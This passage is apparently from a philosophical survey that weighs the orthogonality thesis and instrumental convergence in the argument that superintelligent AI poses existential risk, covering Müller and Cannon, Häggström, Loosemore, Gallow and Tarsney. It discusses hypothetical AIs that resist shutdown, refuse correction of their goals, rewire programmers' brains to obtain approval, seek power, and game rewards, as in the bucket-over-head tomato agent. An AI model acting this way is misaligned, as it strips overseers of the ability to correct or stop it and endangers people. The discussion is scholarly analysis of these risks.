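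*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) makes the more modest claim that training a system to be very good at means-ends reasoning doesn't guarantee that it will have any particular final goal, such as human welfare. The danger argument needs at least this claim, as well as some reason to think that bad goals are a realistic prospect and not just possible.

### The soldier, the general and the Go machine

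Müller and Cannon reduce the case for danger to two premises. The first is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. The second is that any level of intelligence can be combined with any goals. The conclusion is that superintelligent AI poses an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction.

They think both premises are true, but only if "intelligence" changes its meaning. In the premise about control it means general intelligence, the whole range of human cognitive abilities, because Bostrom defines a superintelligence as greatly exceeding us in virtually all domains of interest. People can judge their own goals, so a machine that exceeded us in everything could do so too. In the orthogonality thesis, "intelligence" means only instrumental intelligence. They set out the problem in a table, and the question marks are theirs:

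| | Orthogonality | Existential risk |
|---|---|---|
| Instrumental intelligence | Consistent | Inconsistent? |
| General intelligence | Inconsistent? | Consistent |

A defender of the argument has to find one kind of intelligence that is consistent with both orthogonality and a threat to people. General intelligence seems to conflict with orthogonality, because a person brought up to count grains of sand could ask whether this was worth doing, and stop. Instrumental intelligence seems too narrow to threaten anyone. For example, AlphaGo plays Go at a superhuman level but knows nothing about the world beyond the board.

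To become dangerous, such a program would have to work out that it runs on a computer, that the computer needs electricity, and that people can switch it off. Müller and Cannon call this moving to a wider "frame". They compare a foot soldier, who looks for good ways to carry out an order, with a general, who has to keep working out what the problem is as the battle changes and may decide to lose a battle to win the war. They think an AI would need the general's kind of intelligence to threaten humanity, and they don't see why a machine that could question so much would never question its final goal.

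They then imagine a vastly improved Go program and list fourteen thoughts it might have. Defenders of the danger argument supposedly allow it the first four and deny it the other ten. Some of them, in paraphrase, are:

| Thoughts the machine can have | Thoughts it supposedly cannot have |
|---|---|
| I could win by bribing my opponent, so I will rob a bank. | Winning by better play is more honourable than winning by bribery. |
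| I cannot win if I am turned off. | Some things matter more than my winning at Go. |
| Dominating the world would help me reach my goals. | Dominating the world might cause suffering and violate rights. |
| Killing everyone would improve my chances. | Some goals are better than others. |

Müller and Cannon call the line between the two columns arbitrary.

The general is a less helpful example than they suppose. She gives up a battle to help win the war, so she has changed her means but not her final goal. She might also ask whether the war is just, but she could be excellent at winning wars without ever asking. Many skilled generals have fought for terrible causes. The example shows that an agent can consider a very wide range of facts without changing its final goal, which is what the orthogonality thesis needs.

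### Four ways to keep a goal

The mathematician Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replied within months. He thinks instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. Müller and Cannon had listed four ways in which a superintelligence might keep a bad goal, and he takes them in turn:

1. It is unable to reflect on its goals. Häggström rejects this, because by definition a superintelligence can do any kind of thinking that we can.
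2. It is able to reflect on them but doesn't. He leaves this open. A capable machine would often reconsider its instrumental goals, such as whether to buy steel or mine it, but how often it questioned its final goal might depend on its design.
3. It reflects on its final goal but doesn't revise it. He expects this outcome in all but a few special situations.
4. It revises its goal but doesn't act on the new one. He rejects this, because a machine's goal is simply whatever its actions aim at.

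His argument for the third answer starts from the fact that comparing two goals requires a standard. Suppose a paperclip maximiser considers changing its goal to preserving ecosystems. It hasn't changed its goal yet, so it still judges the options by the number of paperclips. If it predicts that keeping its goal would produce a billion paperclips and switching would produce a thousand, it will keep its goal. Most parents would similarly refuse a pill that made them happy but indifferent to their children, even though they would have no regrets after taking it.

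Bostrom calls this "goal-content integrity". Like Omohundro, he expects it of agents with very different final goals.

The same test can also favour switching. In Häggström's example, a more powerful AI kidnaps the paperclip maximiser, reads its code and orders it to adopt the goal of preserving ecosystems. If it refuses, the kidnapper will smash it and destroy every paperclip it comes across. If it obeys, the kidnapper will build and maintain a heap of 10^17 paperclips, as big as Kebnekaise, Sweden's highest mountain. Obeying leads to more paperclips, so the maximiser rewrites its goal. (He notes that this works under the two classical theories of rational decision but apparently not under a newer one, functional decision theory, which its inventors devised partly to protect an agent against this kind of blackmail.)

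Bostrom gives less dramatic exceptions. If other agents could read a machine's goals and would deal only with partners they trusted, the machine might gain by making promise-keeping one of its final goals. It might also delete part of a goal if storing that part took more resources than it was ever likely to justify.

*An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020), co-authored by Häggström, uses cases like these to distinguish two versions of the thesis. In the strong version, more or less any goal is compatible with any level of intelligence in every environment. In the weak version, each combination only has to be possible in some environment. The kidnapping refutes the strong version but not the weak one. The danger argument requires something in between, because it depends on a dangerous goal being able to survive in the environment we live in.

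None of these exceptions helps Müller and Cannon much. The kidnapped machine changes its goal because obeying serves its old goal better, without recognizing that making paperclips is a poor goal.

### Considering a claim and accepting it

Häggström thinks the two columns of thoughts look arbitrary because "accessible" is ambiguous. A claim is weakly accessible to a machine if the machine can consider whether it is true, and strongly accessible if the machine can also conclude that it is true. A superintelligence could consider all fourteen thoughts, since we can. But greater intelligence makes an agent less likely to conclude that a false claim is true, for example that the moon is made of green cheese.

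So it matters whether the thoughts in the second column are true, which depends on what words like "better" mean. If "better" means "leads to more wins at Go", keeping a promise is no better than breaking it when the number of wins is the same. If "better" means something independent of the machine's goal, such as "causes less suffering", the machine can agree that keeping the promise is better and still break it, just as a historian can know which sacrifices Roman religion required without feeling any need to make them.

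In an online discussion of their paper, the pair said they had taken the orthogonality thesis to mean that a machine cannot consider such claims. The philosopher Dung, in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, thinks this misreads the thesis, which separates intelligence from final goals but not from moral reasoning. A superintelligence might write the world's best ethics papers without wanting to follow their advice.

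Müller and Cannon consider this possibility, which they call moral insight without moral motivation. They ask whether such insight is possible, whether a superintelligence could lack motivation, and whether it would be dangerous if it did. But a machine that lacks moral motivation can still have other motivations. The Go machine would be dangerous because it is strongly motivated to win.

They also suggest that defenders could save the thesis with relativism, the view that any goal is as good as any other. They warn that defenders would then have to call extinction a risk only "in my ethics", and couldn't discuss whether other people's ethics were better. Häggström calls this a straw man, because he is highly sceptical of objective moral truths himself and still argues about ethics almost every day.

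His reply is a good answer to the charge that there are some thoughts the machine can't have. But he goes too far when he says that all intelligence can count as instrumental because every mental skill can serve some goal. A skill that serves a goal can also change it. For example, someone who reads novels to learn how to manipulate people may end up caring about them. We can't settle whether machines would change in this way by defining intelligence, because it depends on how they learn.

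People do seem to revise their deepest goals, so defenders of the argument have to explain why machines would be different. Häggström suggests that we change our goals partly because we don't know what we want, whereas a paperclip maximiser would know exactly. Dung suggests that our final goals may be biological drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which nobody revises. A hunger striker, for instance, refuses food but is still hungry. Dung's suggestion can be made to fit almost any case, because whenever someone's values change, a defender can call the old values a means to some hidden drive. It would be safer to admit that people sometimes change their final goals but deny that every capable machine must.

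### Invalid, or valid with a disputed premise?

Müller and Cannon are right that the argument, as they word it, is invalid if "intelligence" means general intelligence in one premise and instrumental intelligence in the other. They add that it remains invalid even if general intelligence includes instrumental intelligence, since the orthogonality thesis would then cover only part of what a superintelligence can do.

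But the repair is easy. In the online discussion, the authors offered a more formal version:

1. If there is a realistic prospect of a superintelligent AI that is out of human control and can have any goals, AI poses an existential risk.
2. There is such a prospect.
3. So AI poses an existential risk.

This argument is valid, because the conclusion must be true if both premises are. The authors now objected that the second premise is doubtful, since one system might not be able to meet both conditions. They also accepted that "would be out of control" may be stronger than the argument needs, since most people who worry about AI say only that it could be.

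A defender can drop the word "intelligence", as Chalmers did for the growth argument. Suppose there is a 50% chance that someone will build a machine with whatever abilities it takes to overpower humanity, and that any such machine has a 20% chance of having goals that conflict with our survival. Then there is a 10% chance that someone will build a machine with both the abilities and the conflicting goals. The numbers are arbitrary, but the reasoning is valid and doesn't use any word in two senses.

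The original argument is therefore best understood as valid, though its defenders sometimes state it badly. Its disputed premise is that the abilities needed to overpower humanity would not by themselves give a machine goals we could live with. Müller and Cannon's point about frames is still an argument against this premise. Perhaps any machine able to take such a wide view of its situation would also come to question its goal.

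For that to protect us, the machine would have to question its final goal, revise it, and end up with one compatible with our survival. The last step needs its own argument. Two supporters of rival football clubs could both become brilliant without either changing sides, and a machine that gave up paperclips might adopt a goal just as deadly. When a reader raised a similar point, the authors answered that they might be assuming that reflection on goals would not have random results. But non-random results could still be bad for us.

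Häggström considers which goals a machine might settle on if it kept revising its goal. If the orthogonality thesis is true, it could settle on most goals. At the other extreme, it could settle on only one, the goal that an objectively true morality prescribes. There could also be a limited number, some good for us and some terrible, and designers would then need to give the machine an initial goal close enough to a good one.

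### Moral realism as an escape

If every capable machine ended up with the single goal that morality prescribes, D2 would be false. Häggström takes this possibility seriously and says that it would defeat most of his reply. It requires three views to be true together, and he calls the combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order":

- Moral realism is the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks or wants. On this view, "torturing people for fun is wrong" is a fact that we discover, like "7 is a prime number".
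- The second view is that any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn these truths. Häggström calls it "moral cognitivism", a name that philosophers more often give to the view that moral judgements can be true or false. If moral truths existed but nobody could find them out, a superintelligence wouldn't be able to follow them.
- Moral internalism, in his sense, is the view that knowing what is right compels an agent to do it. Without it, the machine could discover that killing us was wrong and do it anyway.

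He admits that his own reasoning here is partly circular. The biologist Patrik Lindenfors had asked him why a supremely intelligent paperclip maximiser couldn't see that preserving ecosystems was a better goal. He answered that if it switched for that reason, paperclips had never been its final goal. Its real goal would have been something like "make paperclips until you find a worthier goal". This answer assumes that a highly intelligent machine can have a stable final goal, which would be false if the Tall Order were true.

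The circularity affects only part of Häggström's reply. Programmers can write a program that scores every option, including changes to its own code, by the expected number of paperclips. Such a program will keep its goal unless switching scores higher. But Häggström needs further argument to show that the program could become superintelligent and still work this way.

In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong tries to supply that argument. He starts with AIXI, a theoretical agent that would be superintelligent and can pursue essentially any goal, expressed as a reward. Müller and Cannon point out that AIXI and similar systems cannot revise their rewards. This is true, but it helps Armstrong's case, because AIXI could then be supremely capable without being able to question its goal. However, AIXI's ability comes from unlimited computation, so it may tell us little about machines that have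 to learn efficiently. Armstrong also argues that physically possible agents could have essentially arbitrary goals.

Even the Tall Order wouldn't guarantee our survival, because the true morality might not favour it. In his 2014 book, Bostrom considers the possibility that only the total amount of pleasure matters morally. A superintelligence that acted on this view would turn all the matter it could reach, including human brains, into whatever produced the most pleasure per kilogram. As a compromise, he suggests leaving the Milky Way to us and converting the other hundred billion or so galaxies.

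So the escape depends on four claims: the three in the Tall Order and the claim that the true morality would let us live. Someone who gives the first claim an 80% chance, and each of the others an 80% chance if the earlier ones are true, should think the escape about 41% likely to work.

In survey figures that Dung quotes, 65% of specialists in the foundations of ethics accept or lean towards moral realism, and 41% accept or lean towards internalism. If the two opinions were independent, about 27% would hold both. Dung thinks realists are more likely than others to reject internalism, so the true share is probably lower.

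Häggström concludes that uncertainty about the Tall Order lowers the risk but doesn't remove it. If AI had a 10% chance of destroying us with the Tall Order false and no chance with it true, a 20% chance that it was true would reduce the overall risk to 8%. Showing that the risk is above zero is a very low standard, since even a tiny risk would meet it. His own estimate of the risk, roughly 10% over the next hundred years, comes from a separate, book-length argument.

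### What internalism would change

Dung thinks Häggström concedes too much. He argues that internalism is a claim about what counts as a moral judgement, and it doesn't predict how machines will behave. His example is an "amoralist", who understands moral philosophy very well and is completely unmoved by it, as some psychopaths may be. Internalists don't deny that such people exist. They say that when an amoralist calls killing wrong, this isn't a genuine moral judgement, because it lacks the usual connection with motivation.

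The same would apply to a machine that said killing was wrong and then killed us to make paperclips. An internalist would say that it had never sincerely judged killing to be wrong, but the machine would be just as dangerous whether or not the internalist was right.

A critic might reply that a real superintelligence could make genuine moral judgements. If such judgements must include motivation, this reply assumes that every sufficiently intelligent machine will come to care about morality, and so that the orthogonality thesis is false. The critic would need to support that assumption with evidence about how minds develop, because a definition of moral judgement can't establish it. Many internalists also hold a weaker view, on which moral judgements motivate only people who are, for example, psychologically normal or practically rational, and a machine might be neither.

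*Against Coercion* (2026) relies on the stronger connection. It argues that if moral realism is true and a future AI is a genuine moral agent, the AI will adopt objective values whatever its designers want. But the paper also says that moral agents can break moral laws, and that this is why we can blame them. If so, a machine could be a genuine moral agent and still behave terribly, as many people do.

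### Whether the thesis depends on Hume

The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume held that beliefs alone cannot move anyone to act. Believing that it is raining makes you take an umbrella only if you want to stay dry. If Hume was right, no moral discovery could change what a machine does unless the machine already had some desire that the discovery bore on. This would support the orthogonality thesis, but Bostrom says the thesis doesn't depend on it. Even if some beliefs can motivate by themselves, he sees three ways in which it could be true:

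- The agent might have other desires strong enough to override those beliefs.
- It might become extremely intelligent without ever acquiring them.
- It might have such an alien design that nothing in it worked like a human belief or desire.

He is right that none of these requires Hume's theory, but they don't protect the thesis from every rival theory. The first fails if moral beliefs are stronger than any desire, and the second fails if enough intelligence always brings those beliefs. A critic who holds both views can still reject the thesis for any machine that has beliefs and desires, but would then have to explain why the alien design is impossible.

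Bostrom also allows that there may be objective moral facts that motivate anyone who fully understands them. Even then, he argues, a machine might be excellent at prediction and planning but lack the faculty needed to understand those facts fully. He borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pain in the normal way, except that he never cares about pain on a future Tuesday. The man may be irrational, but he could still be very good at planning.

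This reply is the defenders' most vulnerable to Müller and Cannon's objection. A machine that lacked the faculty for understanding morality would not exceed us in every domain of interest, so by Bostrom's broad definition it might not be a superintelligence. But D1 requires only that it outmatch us. Dung notes that an AI could plausibly overpower humanity by being better at some strategically important things, without being a superintelligence. A defender who says this must give up the broad definition throughout the danger argument, but loses little by doing so, because nothing in D1 to D3 requires the machine to be good at ethics.

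### Goals that come with the abilities

The more practical objection is that machines may acquire certain values as they become capable. In people, intelligence and decency seem somewhat correlated. According to Dung's own summary of *Is Superintelligence Necessarily Moral?*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson pointed out that very few great scientists of the twentieth century supported Nazi Germany. But the regime found enough capable engineers to build its rockets, and a loose correlation offers little protection when one exception could be fatal.

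Dung discusses a reason for the connection offered by the philosopher Peter Railton, who suggests that learning to respond well to evidence and learning to respond well to moral considerations may depend on each other. If so, engineers might be unable to remove a machine's moral sensitivity without damaging its ability to solve problems. An immoral superintelligence would then be hard to build, though Railton doesn't claim it would be impossible. That difficulty would threaten the danger argument more than any refutation of the strictest form of the orthogonality thesis would.

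*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues more broadly that evolved intelligence always comes with values, because perception, learning and reasoning evolved to help organisms survive and flourish. It concludes that a machine that turned the Earth into paperclips is highly unrealistic. This may be a good account of animals, but engineers train AI systems for other purposes. Even evolved values need not be kind. A young cuckoo pushes the other eggs out of the nest because doing so helped its ancestors survive.

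*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* accepts that an intelligent paperclip maximiser is logically possible but doubts that it would last. Where machines compete and improve themselves, those whose goals favour greater intelligence and more options should outlast the rest. The paperclip maximiser would lose, and so might any machine devoted to human welfare. This argument counts against arbitrary goals lasting, but it doesn't guarantee that the winners would be compatible with us. A contest that rewarded the pursuit of intelligence above all else would make D3 more plausible.

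Dung finds some support for the orthogonality thesis in current methods. In reinforcement learning, a system learns to collect a reward, which its engineers can define in almost any way. Some systems that learned to play video games became very skilled at something pointless, going round in circles forever to score points. Dung infers that a system's goal is independent of its skill, because the reward fixes the goal and training supplies the skill.

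Dung's inference is a little too simple, since the AI that Salib describes was rewarded for opening chests but learned to collect keys. But that case also counts against the idea that skill brings good goals. Dung himself sees a larger gap. A simple reward may be enough to produce skill at a video game, but nobody knows whether it could produce the wide range of abilities a superintelligence would need. If only a few kinds of training could do that, they might also limit the goals that result.

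Today's most capable systems learn from an enormous amount of human writing and absorb human moral ideas from it. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) cites research in which language models show consistently high moral understanding, and argues that we can't assume a superintelligence would understand morality badly. Most defenders can accept this, because they worry about what the machine would care about. *Architectural Wisdom* (2026) frames the distinction as one between intelligence, which pursues a goal, and wisdom, which involves asking whether the goal is worth pursuing. But it supports the distinction partly by citing the orthogonality thesis, and that citation won't persuade a critic who rejects the thesis.

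Railton's hypothesis would be a better place to look for evidence, because researchers could test it. They could train otherwise similar systems to pursue goals that people find admirable, pointless or repellent, and compare how well the systems handled unfamiliar problems. If the systems with bad goals reasoned just as well, the hypothesis would lose support. If they reasoned consistently worse, and the gap grew as the systems became more capable, defenders of the danger argument would have to explain how a machine with bad goals could outmatch us.

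## Whether the danger needs malice or stupidity

Most possible goals have nothing to do with people. A machine that wanted only paperclips would have no wish to kill anyone, but according to D3 it would probably destroy us anyway. Many critics think this could happen only if the machine hated us or badly misunderstood its makers, and they doubt that a superintelligence would do either.

### Three kinds of harm

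Suppose your neighbour kills your favourite tree. He might have done it out of:

- Malice. He dislikes you and poisons the tree to upset you.
- Misunderstanding. You asked him to trim it, and he thought you said to cut it down.
- Indifference. He knows you love the tree, but he wants a garage, and he digs through the roots to lay the foundations.

Critics usually attack the first two. *Criticisms of intelligence explosion*, a page that collects objections and answers them, quotes the computer designer Jeff Hawkins, who says that no intelligent machine will wake up one day and decide to enslave its creators. The page answers that this is true, but that most runaway superintelligences would kill us inadvertently. It also quotes John Casti, who expects people and machines to coexist more or less peacefully "unless human interests start to interfere with those of the machines", which is the case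 that worries defenders of the danger argument.

Defenders say the danger comes from machines being indifferent to us. *Instrumental Convergence*, another page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes this as "not malice, but indifference". Showing that machines won't hate us therefore doesn't weaken the argument for danger. But "inadvertently" is too mild a word for what defenders have in mind. The neighbour with the garage knew what would happen to the tree. An indifferent machine might also kill people on purpose, for example to stop them switching it off, without feeling anything about them.

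### Pinker's dilemma

In *Enlightenment Now* (2018), the psychologist Steven Pinker objected that stories of AI disaster require a machine brilliant enough to remake matter yet foolish enough to misread a simple request. We can put his objection as a dilemma. If a machine is clever enough to overpower us, it is clever enough to know what we meant, and if it isn't, we can stop it.

Against misunderstanding, this is a good argument. A machine that could outmanoeuvre governments would have to understand people very well, and it would hardly be baffled by "make us happy". (A stupid machine could still do great damage if people put it in charge of a power grid, but the danger argument is about superintelligence.)

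Defenders are partly responsible for the objection, because their stories often sound like tales of a stupid genie. The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagined people asking a superintelligence to cure cancer as quickly as possible. Within weeks it has given every living person several tumours, because that is the fastest way to run the trials. The story is about the goal the machine's makers gave it, which included speed and left out everything else they cared about, but it can sound as though the machine misread the request.

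In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad describes a real agent that researchers rewarded for reducing the number of dry tomatoes it could see. It learned to put a bucket over its head. The reward was not quite what the researchers wanted, and they had given the agent no instruction that it could have misread.

So there is a third possibility besides malice and stupidity, in which the makers make a mistake that the machine understands perfectly. Pinker's supporters can answer that competent engineers would find the mistake in testing. They may be right, but that is a claim about engineering and doesn't show that the argument is incoherent.

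### Loosemore's charge

The AI researcher Richard Loosemore made a sharper version of the objection in 2014 and 2015. He had earlier co-written a paper arguing that an intelligence explosion is probable, so he disputes only the danger argument.

His main example is an AI whose makers tell it to make people happy. It decides to put everyone on a dopamine drip, by force if necessary, and it carries on when its makers object. Loosemore thinks this machine is incoherent as its inventors describe it:

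1. A superintelligence would know a lot about its own design, including the fact that its reasoning can go wrong.
2. Its makers tell it that the drip is an error of exactly this kind, and everything it knows about people supports them.
3. It goes ahead as if its conclusion could not be wrong.
4. So it knows that it is fallible, and its design makes it act as if it were infallible.

He calls the assumption behind step 3 the "Doctrine of Logical Infallibility". He argues that a machine clever enough to be unstoppable would notice the conflict and redesign itself to remove it. He also asks why the machine would go wrong only about happiness. If it regularly acted on plans that defeated their own purpose, it would have done so throughout its development and never become superintelligent.

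Loosemore's objection is harder to answer than Pinker's because he assumes only that a clever machine would try to be consistent, not that it would share our morality.

### Knowing and caring

Rob Bensinger, a writer on AI safety, had already answered an earlier statement of Loosemore's view in 2013. He compared the machine to a genie that knows exactly what you meant by your wish, perhaps better than you do, but doesn't care. *Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?* gives the same answer on behalf of Yudkowsky, whose scenarios Loosemore was criticising. According to the paper, Yudkowsky expects the machine to listen to the protests and learn that its makers now think its goal was a mistake. It would carry on because nobody had programmed it to want what its makers want.

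Suppose a programmer tries to write a program for losing chess but mistakenly writes one that plays ordinary chess to win. A far cleverer version of this program might read the programmer's notes and work out what had happened. It would still play to win, because it chooses moves by their chance of winning, and the notes don't affect that chance.

There is no contradiction in this. Loosemore's step 2 treats errors in the machine's beliefs as the same kind of error as its makers' mistake in setting its goal. Knowing that its beliefs can be wrong gives the machine a reason to check them. But it didn't reach its final goal by reasoning, so doubts about its reasoning don't give it the same reason to doubt the goal. It can agree that its makers made a mistake without having made one itself.

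Bensinger objected to the suggestion that we tell the machine to do what we mean, because programmers have to write its first version before it is clever enough to understand that instruction. They can't ask the finished superintelligence how to write that version. Once the machine is clever enough, it will understand the instruction, but it will adopt it as a goal only if something in its present goal favours doing so.

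### Where Loosemore is right

Loosemore's argument works for a machine whose goal is to do what people mean. Suppose two machines have both come up with the dopamine drip. The first machine's goal is to maximize dopamine in human brains. The second machine's goal is to produce whatever its makers meant by "happy", and it assigns a 90% probability to the drip being what they meant. Suppose also that the makers are 5% likely to object if the drip is what they meant, and 95% likely if it isn't. Once they object, the second machine should lower its probability to 32%. If it went ahead as though it were certain, it would be failing by its own standard, as Loosemore says. The first machine could calculate the same 32% and still install the drips, because its goal doesn't depend on what its makers meant.

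Loosemore's reply to another of Yudkowsky's stories has the same strength and limit. Yudkowsky imagined an AI that must check its plans with its programmers, so it rewires their brains to make them say yes. Loosemore asks why it didn't check whether they minded the rewiring. He is right that the story makes no sense if the AI's goal is to do only what they would approve of, but rewiring works very well if its goal is to hear the word "yes". The two goals might produce exactly the same behaviour during training, because a machine that can't yet rewire anyone has to propose plans the programmers really approve of to get a yes.

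Loosemore also complained that the stories assume one type of machine, a logical reasoner with an explicit goal and a utility function. He said nobody had built one with anything like human intelligence, whereas about seven billion human brains already worked by weighing many loose constraints at once. His complaint has held up, since today's language models are not logical reasoners of that kind. They also understand ordinary requests long before they could overpower anyone, so companies can train them to act on that understanding. This makes Bensinger's problem about the order of events less serious than it looked in 2013.

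Thorstad tried Russell's example on the language model GPT-4o, asking it to suppose that it was a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. He then asked whether it would consider giving everyone tumours. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This shows that the model understands the request, which counts against scenarios in which an AI causes disaster by misunderstanding what it was asked to do. It is weaker evidence that the model cares, because a model could describe the right choice without being motivated to make it.

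### What replaces malice

If a machine doesn't hate us and hasn't misunderstood us, defenders need another reason to expect a conflict. They find it in instrumental convergence. Bostrom lists five things that would help with a very wide range of final goals:

- Survival. A machine that no longer exists can't work towards its goal.
- Keeping its goal. If it stops wanting paperclips, it will probably make fewer of them.
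- Better thinking, which leads to better plans.
- Better technology, which gets more out of the same materials.
- Resources. More energy and matter allow more of almost anything, including paperclips and digits of π.

Omohundro's list is much the same. If Anyone Builds It compares the machine to a driver who will probably need to stop for fuel, wherever they are going. This is dangerous even without ill will, because people also use energy and matter and can switch machines off.

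*Instrumental Divergence*, a 2024 philosophy paper by Gallow, gives a clear exception, a machine whose only goal is to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible. If it stopped to develop new technology or stockpile raw materials, you would get your milk later. Bostrom claims only that the five things help with many goals in many situations, so one exception doesn't refute him, and we need to know how common exceptions are.

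We also need to know whether a machine would pursue something just because it would be useful. Gallow points out that a billion dollars would help him pursue his ends, but that he is very unlikely to try to make a billion because of the time it would take and the risk of failure. He accuses some defenders of sliding from "it would be useful to have" to "it would be rational to pursue". In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin similarly argues that Bostrom's argument needs an account of what it is to "promote" a goal. If it means making success more likely, for example, we still have to say more likely than what. Buying a lottery ticket makes me more likely to get rich than doing nothing does, but perhaps less likely than going to work does.

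### Picking goals at random

Gallow tests the thesis by imagining Sia, a superintelligent and perfectly rational agent. We know nothing about her desires, so he treats them as a random draw from all possible desires. No outcome is more likely to please her than any other, and knowing how much she likes one outcome doesn't help us predict how much she likes the rest. If Bostrom is right, she should still be more likely to choose some kinds of action than others.

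His first important result is that, in a one-off decision between any two options A and B with different expected results, Sia is exactly as likely to prefer A to B as B to A. This is true even if A is seizing the power station and B is taking up gardening, because for every set of desires that favours A, there is an equally likely mirror-image set that favours B.

With three or more options, Sia can be more likely to prefer one than the others. If her desires follow a bell curve, she is more likely to choose options that leave less to chance. An option with only one possible outcome can be wonderful or terrible, while the value of an option with a hundred possible outcomes is an average of them, so it is rarely the best. This bias gives little support to Bostrom's list. Gallow thinks it may even make Sia less likely to pursue better thinking and new technology, because their results are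 hard to predict.

He finds two more biases when Sia makes a series of decisions:

- She leans towards choices that lead to more choices. Suppose she can take one of ten prizes, and they come up one a day in an order she knows. Her favourite is equally likely to be any of them, so there is a 90% chance that she will let the first one go.
- She leans towards keeping her desires. Suppose that she can choose freely between X and Y if she keeps them, and that if she changes them she will certainly end up with X. Changing leads to one possible outcome and keeping leads to two. If each of the three is equally likely to be her favourite, she will keep her desires two times out of three.

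The second of these confirms one item on Bostrom's list. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* rejects even this item, arguing that an agent that gives up a goal isn't failing to take the means to a goal it has, because it no longer has that goal. But Sia has to decide before she changes, while she still has the old goal and can see how giving it up would make it less likely to be achieved. The objection would work better against the claim that dropping a goal is irrational than against a prediction about what she will choose.

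A bias toward having more choices can make an agent more likely to risk its survival. In Gallow's example, Sia can either stay safe, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette, which gives her the same choice again if she lives. Other things being equal, the bias makes her more likely to play. Gallow also warns against confusing "more likely" with "likely". For example, people asked to name a number between one and a billion are more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but hardly anyone will say either.

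He concludes that the thesis contains a little truth but is mostly false, and that the three biases don't show that catastrophe is the default outcome.

Gallow's result about pairs of options doesn't rule out a strong tendency to gather resources, though. Suppose Sia has 100 complete plans to choose from, and 99 of them begin with gathering resources. She is as likely to prefer any one plan to any other. Yet if each plan is equally likely to be her favourite, there is a 99% chance that she will begin by gathering resources. When a reader suggested that most random agents would take control early and use it later, Gallow answered that he was not at all confident about what would happen in that decision. So the disagreement is about how many of the plans open to a real machine would involve gaining resources or power. Gallow says he knows of no natural way to assign probabilities to the decisions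 Sia might face, and his proofs can't settle the disagreement without one.

### What counts as more power

Christian Tarsney is more sympathetic to the thesis. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, he too gives an expected-utility maximiser random goals, but he asks specifically about power. An agent has more power, in his sense, if it can bring about a wider range of outcomes, or of chances of outcomes. He proves several things about an agent that has to choose between two positions:

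- If one position offers everything that the other does and something extra, the agent is more likely to choose it. For example, suppose that one position lets the agent have X or Y, and the other lets it have X, Y or Z. If Z is its favourite, which happens a third of the time, it takes the longer menu. Otherwise it doesn't care and picks at random. It therefore takes the longer menu two times out of three.
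- If one position extends the agent's options in every direction, the agent is almost certain to choose it. In a weak position it might have to accept an equal chance of X, Y and Z. In a stronger one it might be able to raise any of them to 60% and leave the others at 20% each. Every agent that isn't completely indifferent will prefer the second.
- If the stronger position gives power over different outcomes, the result is weaker. An agent who can have X or Y is in a better position, in a sense, than one who has to accept a coin toss between V and W, but an agent who likes V and W best will take the coin toss.

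The first two results cover much of Bostrom's list. A surviving agent can do nothing, which is the only option a destroyed agent has, but it can also do other things. New information never reduces an agent's options, because the agent can always ignore it. More money or energy might extend its options in every direction, although Tarsney admits that this requires a good deal of idealisation.

Gallow remarks that if "power" just means the ability to get what you want at no cost, then it is obviously useful, as are free birthday candles. But Tarsney's results also have the nontrivial consequence that agents will run risks for power. Suppose an agent values X at 1, Y at 0.5 and Z at 0. The weak position in the second example is then worth 0.5 to it and the strong one 0.7. For the chance to move from the weak position to the strong one, it should accept a risk of up to about 28% of ending up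 with Z, its worst outcome.

The last result limits all the others. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict what random agents will choose. Take ten outcomes and two positions. In the first, the agent can rule out one outcome and has an equal chance of each of the other nine. In the second, it can raise the chance of one outcome to 25% and has an equal chance of each of the others. Here is how likely two different agents are to get an outcome they like:

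| Agent | Can rule out one outcome | Can boost one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Dislikes one outcome, likes the other nine | 100% | 92% |
| Likes one outcome, dislikes the other nine | 11% | 25% |

The first agent wants protection, and the second wants a better chance at its one good outcome. We can't tell which position is more powerful without knowing something about the agent's goals. Most real choices are like this because they add some options and remove others, and for such choices instrumental convergence may predict nothing.

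Absolute power is an important exception. An agent that had it could bring about any outcome it liked, so no other position could be better for it, whatever its goals. Nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive. Tarsney therefore thinks the thesis is more informative about a machine with a good chance of ruling the world than about one among many rivals, where even the strongest can't hope for that much power. The danger argument is about the first kind of machine. But this also means that D3 depends partly on D1, since the prediction is most reliable for a machine that could already win.

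Tarsney and Gallow get different results mainly because they count outcomes differently. Gallow lets Sia care about how she gets something, so getting paperclips by conquest and getting them by asking are separate outcomes. No menu of outcomes then contains another, so Tarsney's first two results don't apply. Tarsney's agents care only about where they end up. He accepts that real agents might dislike seeking power, but he thinks that if we know nothing about them, they are no more likely to dislike it than to like it.

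They agree that real machines may not have random goals. Companies train AI for particular purposes, and Tarsney says future systems could have values that discourage them from seeking power. The proofs show what to expect from a machine if we know nothing about its goals, but engineers will usually know something about them.

### From useful to catastrophic

Thorstad separates three claims that defenders tend to conflate: that power would help with many goals, that many agents would pursue it, and that they would pursue it far enough to disempower humanity for good. He observes that money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make the same point about countries. States that seek power don't usually obliterate their competitors, perhaps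 partly because they care at least a little about the people who live there.

A machine need not share all our values for us to survive. Thorstad gives the example of a system that cares slightly too much about people drinking green tea, which would be misaligned but no cause for worry. The danger argument requires a machine that gives far too little weight to human beings, or one whose other goals can grow large enough to outweigh its concern for them.

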